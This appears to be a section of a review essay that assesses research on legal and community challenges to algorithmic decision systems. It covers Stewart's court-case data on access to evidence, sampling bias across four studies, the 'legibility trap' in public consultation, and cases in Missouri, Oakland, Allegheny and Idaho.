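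Whether an agency had an alternative to its algorithm explains more about the ten cases than publicity does. Arkansas had a replacement that began the day after its algorithm ended. Sweden could compare claims with employers' records, and the Los Angeles police could patrol without forecasts. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its formula but had nothing to put in its place, and still uses it. This is awkward for challengers who oppose all scoring, because the alternative that persuades an agency to give up one algorithm may well be another algorithm.

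### Evidence in court

Stewart studied 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 and recorded whether the challengers obtained the challenged system's data, outputs or logic. The cases cover employment, housing, credit, health care, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms, so many of the defendants are companies. Stewart counted a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 as a win.

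| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the 120 cases that had ended, challengers with some access won 101 of 109, and those without won 1 of 11. The six who lost despite full access had all sued online platforms, which American law largely shields from liability for what their users post. Stewart concludes that a challenger must first get the evidence and then find a law that recognises the complaint. Allegheny County, for example, published its method, and the ACLU re-analysed the tool, but parents cannot appeal a score that only advises staff.

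The study also compared the effects of access to evidence and of explanation. Among challengers who had access, those who received a detailed explanation of the decision won 34 of 36 cases, and those who received none won 33 of 35. Four challengers got a detailed explanation but no access, and all four lost. These results strongly suggest that a clearer letter is not a remedy on its own. The reasons in a letter can still matter, though, since Jacobs won in Arkansas precisely because hers gave no proper reason.

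The gap between 101 of 109 and 1 of 11 overstates the effect of access. Lawyers rarely take cases they cannot prove, judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks good, and some defendants settle to avoid embarrassment. Stewart acknowledges this and does not claim that access causes success. Part of the gap also comes from how Stewart coded borderline cases, recording partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the software and no access if their complaint stayed general. Challengers with specific claims are more likely to win anyway.

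SyRI is a good test of that rule, because the state lost largely by keeping its risk model secret. Stewart cites the judgment but presumably counts SyRI as a case with access, since the one win without access is in California, where public outcry and pressure from legislators ended mass lockouts from unemployment benefits.

The group without access is also very small. It has 11 finished cases, or 13 in some of Stewart's tables, and 17 undecided ones. If nine of the undecided cases were won and the other eight lost, the success rate without access would rise from 9 percent to 36 percent.

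### No success rate for community challenges

None of the four studies can show how likely a challenge is to succeed, because of how cases entered their samples. Johnson and colleagues' 24 abandonments out of 40 cases therefore don't imply a 60 percent chance of success.

| Study | What it counted | What it left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redden and colleagues | Systems that governments paused or cancelled | Every system that survived |
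| Johnson and colleagues | Campaigns with enough public material for a timeline | Campaigns that nobody reported |
| Pi and colleagues | Visible disputes, drawn mainly from earlier collections | Quiet complaints and private settlements |
| Stewart | Disputes that reached a court, regulator or formal process | People who never found a lawyer |

The omission matters most for the study by Redden and colleagues, where protest was a factor in 26 of the 61 cancellations and not in the other 35. Suppose governments had run 1,000 systems and 100 had met protest. Governments would then have cancelled 26 percent of the systems that met protest and about 4 percent of the others, and protest would look very effective. If 600 had met protest, the figures would be about 4 percent and 9 percent, and protest would look ineffective or even counterproductive. The 61 cancellations are consistent with both scenarios,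 and nobody knows the real totals because governments do not publish complete lists of the systems they use.

Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 campaigns for variety and stopped adding more when further cases taught them nothing new. This is a sensible way to learn how campaigns work, and they do not present the set as representative. They also counted a product as abandoned even if only one customer had dropped it. PredPol therefore counts as abandoned, although records showed that it still had contracts with dozens of American cities.

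The studies are not independent of one another. Pi and colleagues took cases from Johnson and colleagues' list, which 14 of Pi and colleagues' 43 case summaries cite. Three more systems, including the software that Houston used to rate its teachers, appear in both collections. SyRI and PredPol are in both Redden's sample and Johnson's. Where the studies' findings match, they are often based on the same events.

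Judgements about the outcome differ too. Pi and colleagues record Idaho's formula as both abandoned and unresolved, and record no relief for individuals, although the frozen budgets have protected people for years. They count 16 of 43 disputes that led an organisation to abandon something and seven that brought money or restitution to the people affected. Fewer than half of the 43 disputes concern software used by a public agency, and the rest include a Hollywood strike and a hunger strike outside an AI company.

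### Participation without power

Most people who take part in an official process about a government algorithm are there by invitation, and the main objection to such processes is that they absorb dissent. Pandey and Saxena call the mechanism the "legibility trap", drawing on the political scientist James Scott's argument that states simplify social life into categories they can administer. An agency that consults the public simplifies what it hears in the same way.

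The trap requires three conditions. The agency can be held accountable only for what it has written down. It sets the categories for those records before it hears from anyone. The objections that would constrain it most, such as a demand not to build the system, do not fit those categories.

Suppose a benefits agency holds a meeting about a planned fraud score. Its report form has spaces for attendance, privacy worries and suggested improvements. One claimant asks who can see the scores, and the agency writes this down and later announces tighter access rules. Another says the agency should not score poor people at all. The form has no space for that, so the agency records it as "some concerns" or leaves it out. A kinder chairperson would not change this, because the form's categories were fixed before the meeting.

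Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents, eight from Allegheny County, seven from Detroit and seven from Oakland. In each they noted who speaks, what words describe the residents' contribution, how the agency justifies its decision and where in the document residents appear. They then compared the documents with what community groups had said elsewhere to find what was missing. They argue that in all three places the documents kept the kinds of input that did not constrain the agency. Allegheny's recorded questions about data, and Detroit's recorded opposition together with the vote that defeated it.

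They also argue that being heard repeatedly without an answer is a harm in its own right, because it wears down people's sense that they can act politically. Their evidence is Tawana Petty's exhaustion after years of organising in Detroit. The idea is plausible, but this is very little evidence for it, since years of campaigning would exhaust most people even if officials had answered them.

A 2023 survey by Delgado and colleagues, cited by Pandey and Saxena, supports the basic complaint. Most of the more than 80 participatory AI papers in the survey describe projects that only consulted people. But the survey covers AI projects of all kinds, so it does not measure how often government agencies do the same.

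The document study's conclusions go somewhat beyond its evidence. A document that leaves out an objection does not show that officials never heard or considered it. Official records also sometimes include such objections, as Allegheny's own evaluation and the votes of Oakland's privacy commission show. The study gives stronger evidence that agencies can record dissent without consequences for themselves than that they erase it.

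### Binding review and outside pressure

Pandey and Saxena find a partial way out in Oakland, and they attribute it to four conditions:

- The law gave the city a way to refuse a technology before any particular proposal arrived.
- The reviewing commission was independent of the police.
- The agency had to show that the benefits outweighed the costs.
- It had to report again every year.

In Allegheny, consultation was something the county did and then described. In Oakland it was a legal condition of the council's vote.

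This is a real difference, but the power to refuse lies with the council, not the residents, as the vote on the Flock cameras showed. Residents gained tighter terms, yearly figures and a right to sue.

Few places seem likely to copy the arrangement soon, because surveillance ordinances appear to have almost stopped spreading. Pandey and Saxena cite a count of 25 jurisdictions with some version of one by 2021, and the ACLU's 2026 count is 26 cities, though the two counts may use different definitions.

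People can also bring pressure from outside the official process, as the Scandinavian unions and the parents in St Paul did. Oregon's child welfare agency decided to drop its screening tool two weeks after the Associated Press published its story. Pandey and Saxena accept this point, since they argue that consultation works only when somebody has authority that the agency did not grant. They advise community groups to seek legal rights to records and independent oversight before seeking better workshops.

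### When agencies change course

Pandey and Saxena say a single well-designed participatory process would refute their argument if, without outside legal authority, it gave a community real control over a government system already in use. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed. The closest candidate in the other studies is Missouri, where the state published a new method for deciding who qualified for home care before using it.

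Because the rules were public, outsiders could test them. Legal aid organisations and researchers worked with home care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to see who would lose care. They found errors in the logic and projected severe cuts for a large group. The state delayed the change but had switched to the new method by October 2024. Pi and colleagues report that fewer people lost coverage than first projected.

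This was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because the state could have ignored the results. It changed course anyway, which counts against the view that consultation never constrains an agency. The case does not quite meet Pandey and Saxena's test, because the method was not yet in use, the critics included lawyers who could have sued, and patients did not control what the state adopted. The result would also not satisfy someone who wanted nurses to keep making the decisions.

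The Missouri case also shows why it matters when an account was written. Johnson and colleagues, writing while the change was on hold, cite the state's tool as one that early publicity had helped to stop before it could do harm, but the state was using it a few months later.

Some of what Missouri did would be easy to require elsewhere. It published the rules early, gave outsiders enough time to run real cases through them, and kept the old method going meanwhile. Johnson and colleagues add that agencies should budget for a fallback in case they have to give the system up. Allegheny's call screeners could still overrule the score, so the county could have withdrawn it without inventing a new procedure. Idaho had abolished the reviews in which officials corrected budgets by hand, and it had no working method to go back to when the judge ruled against its formula.
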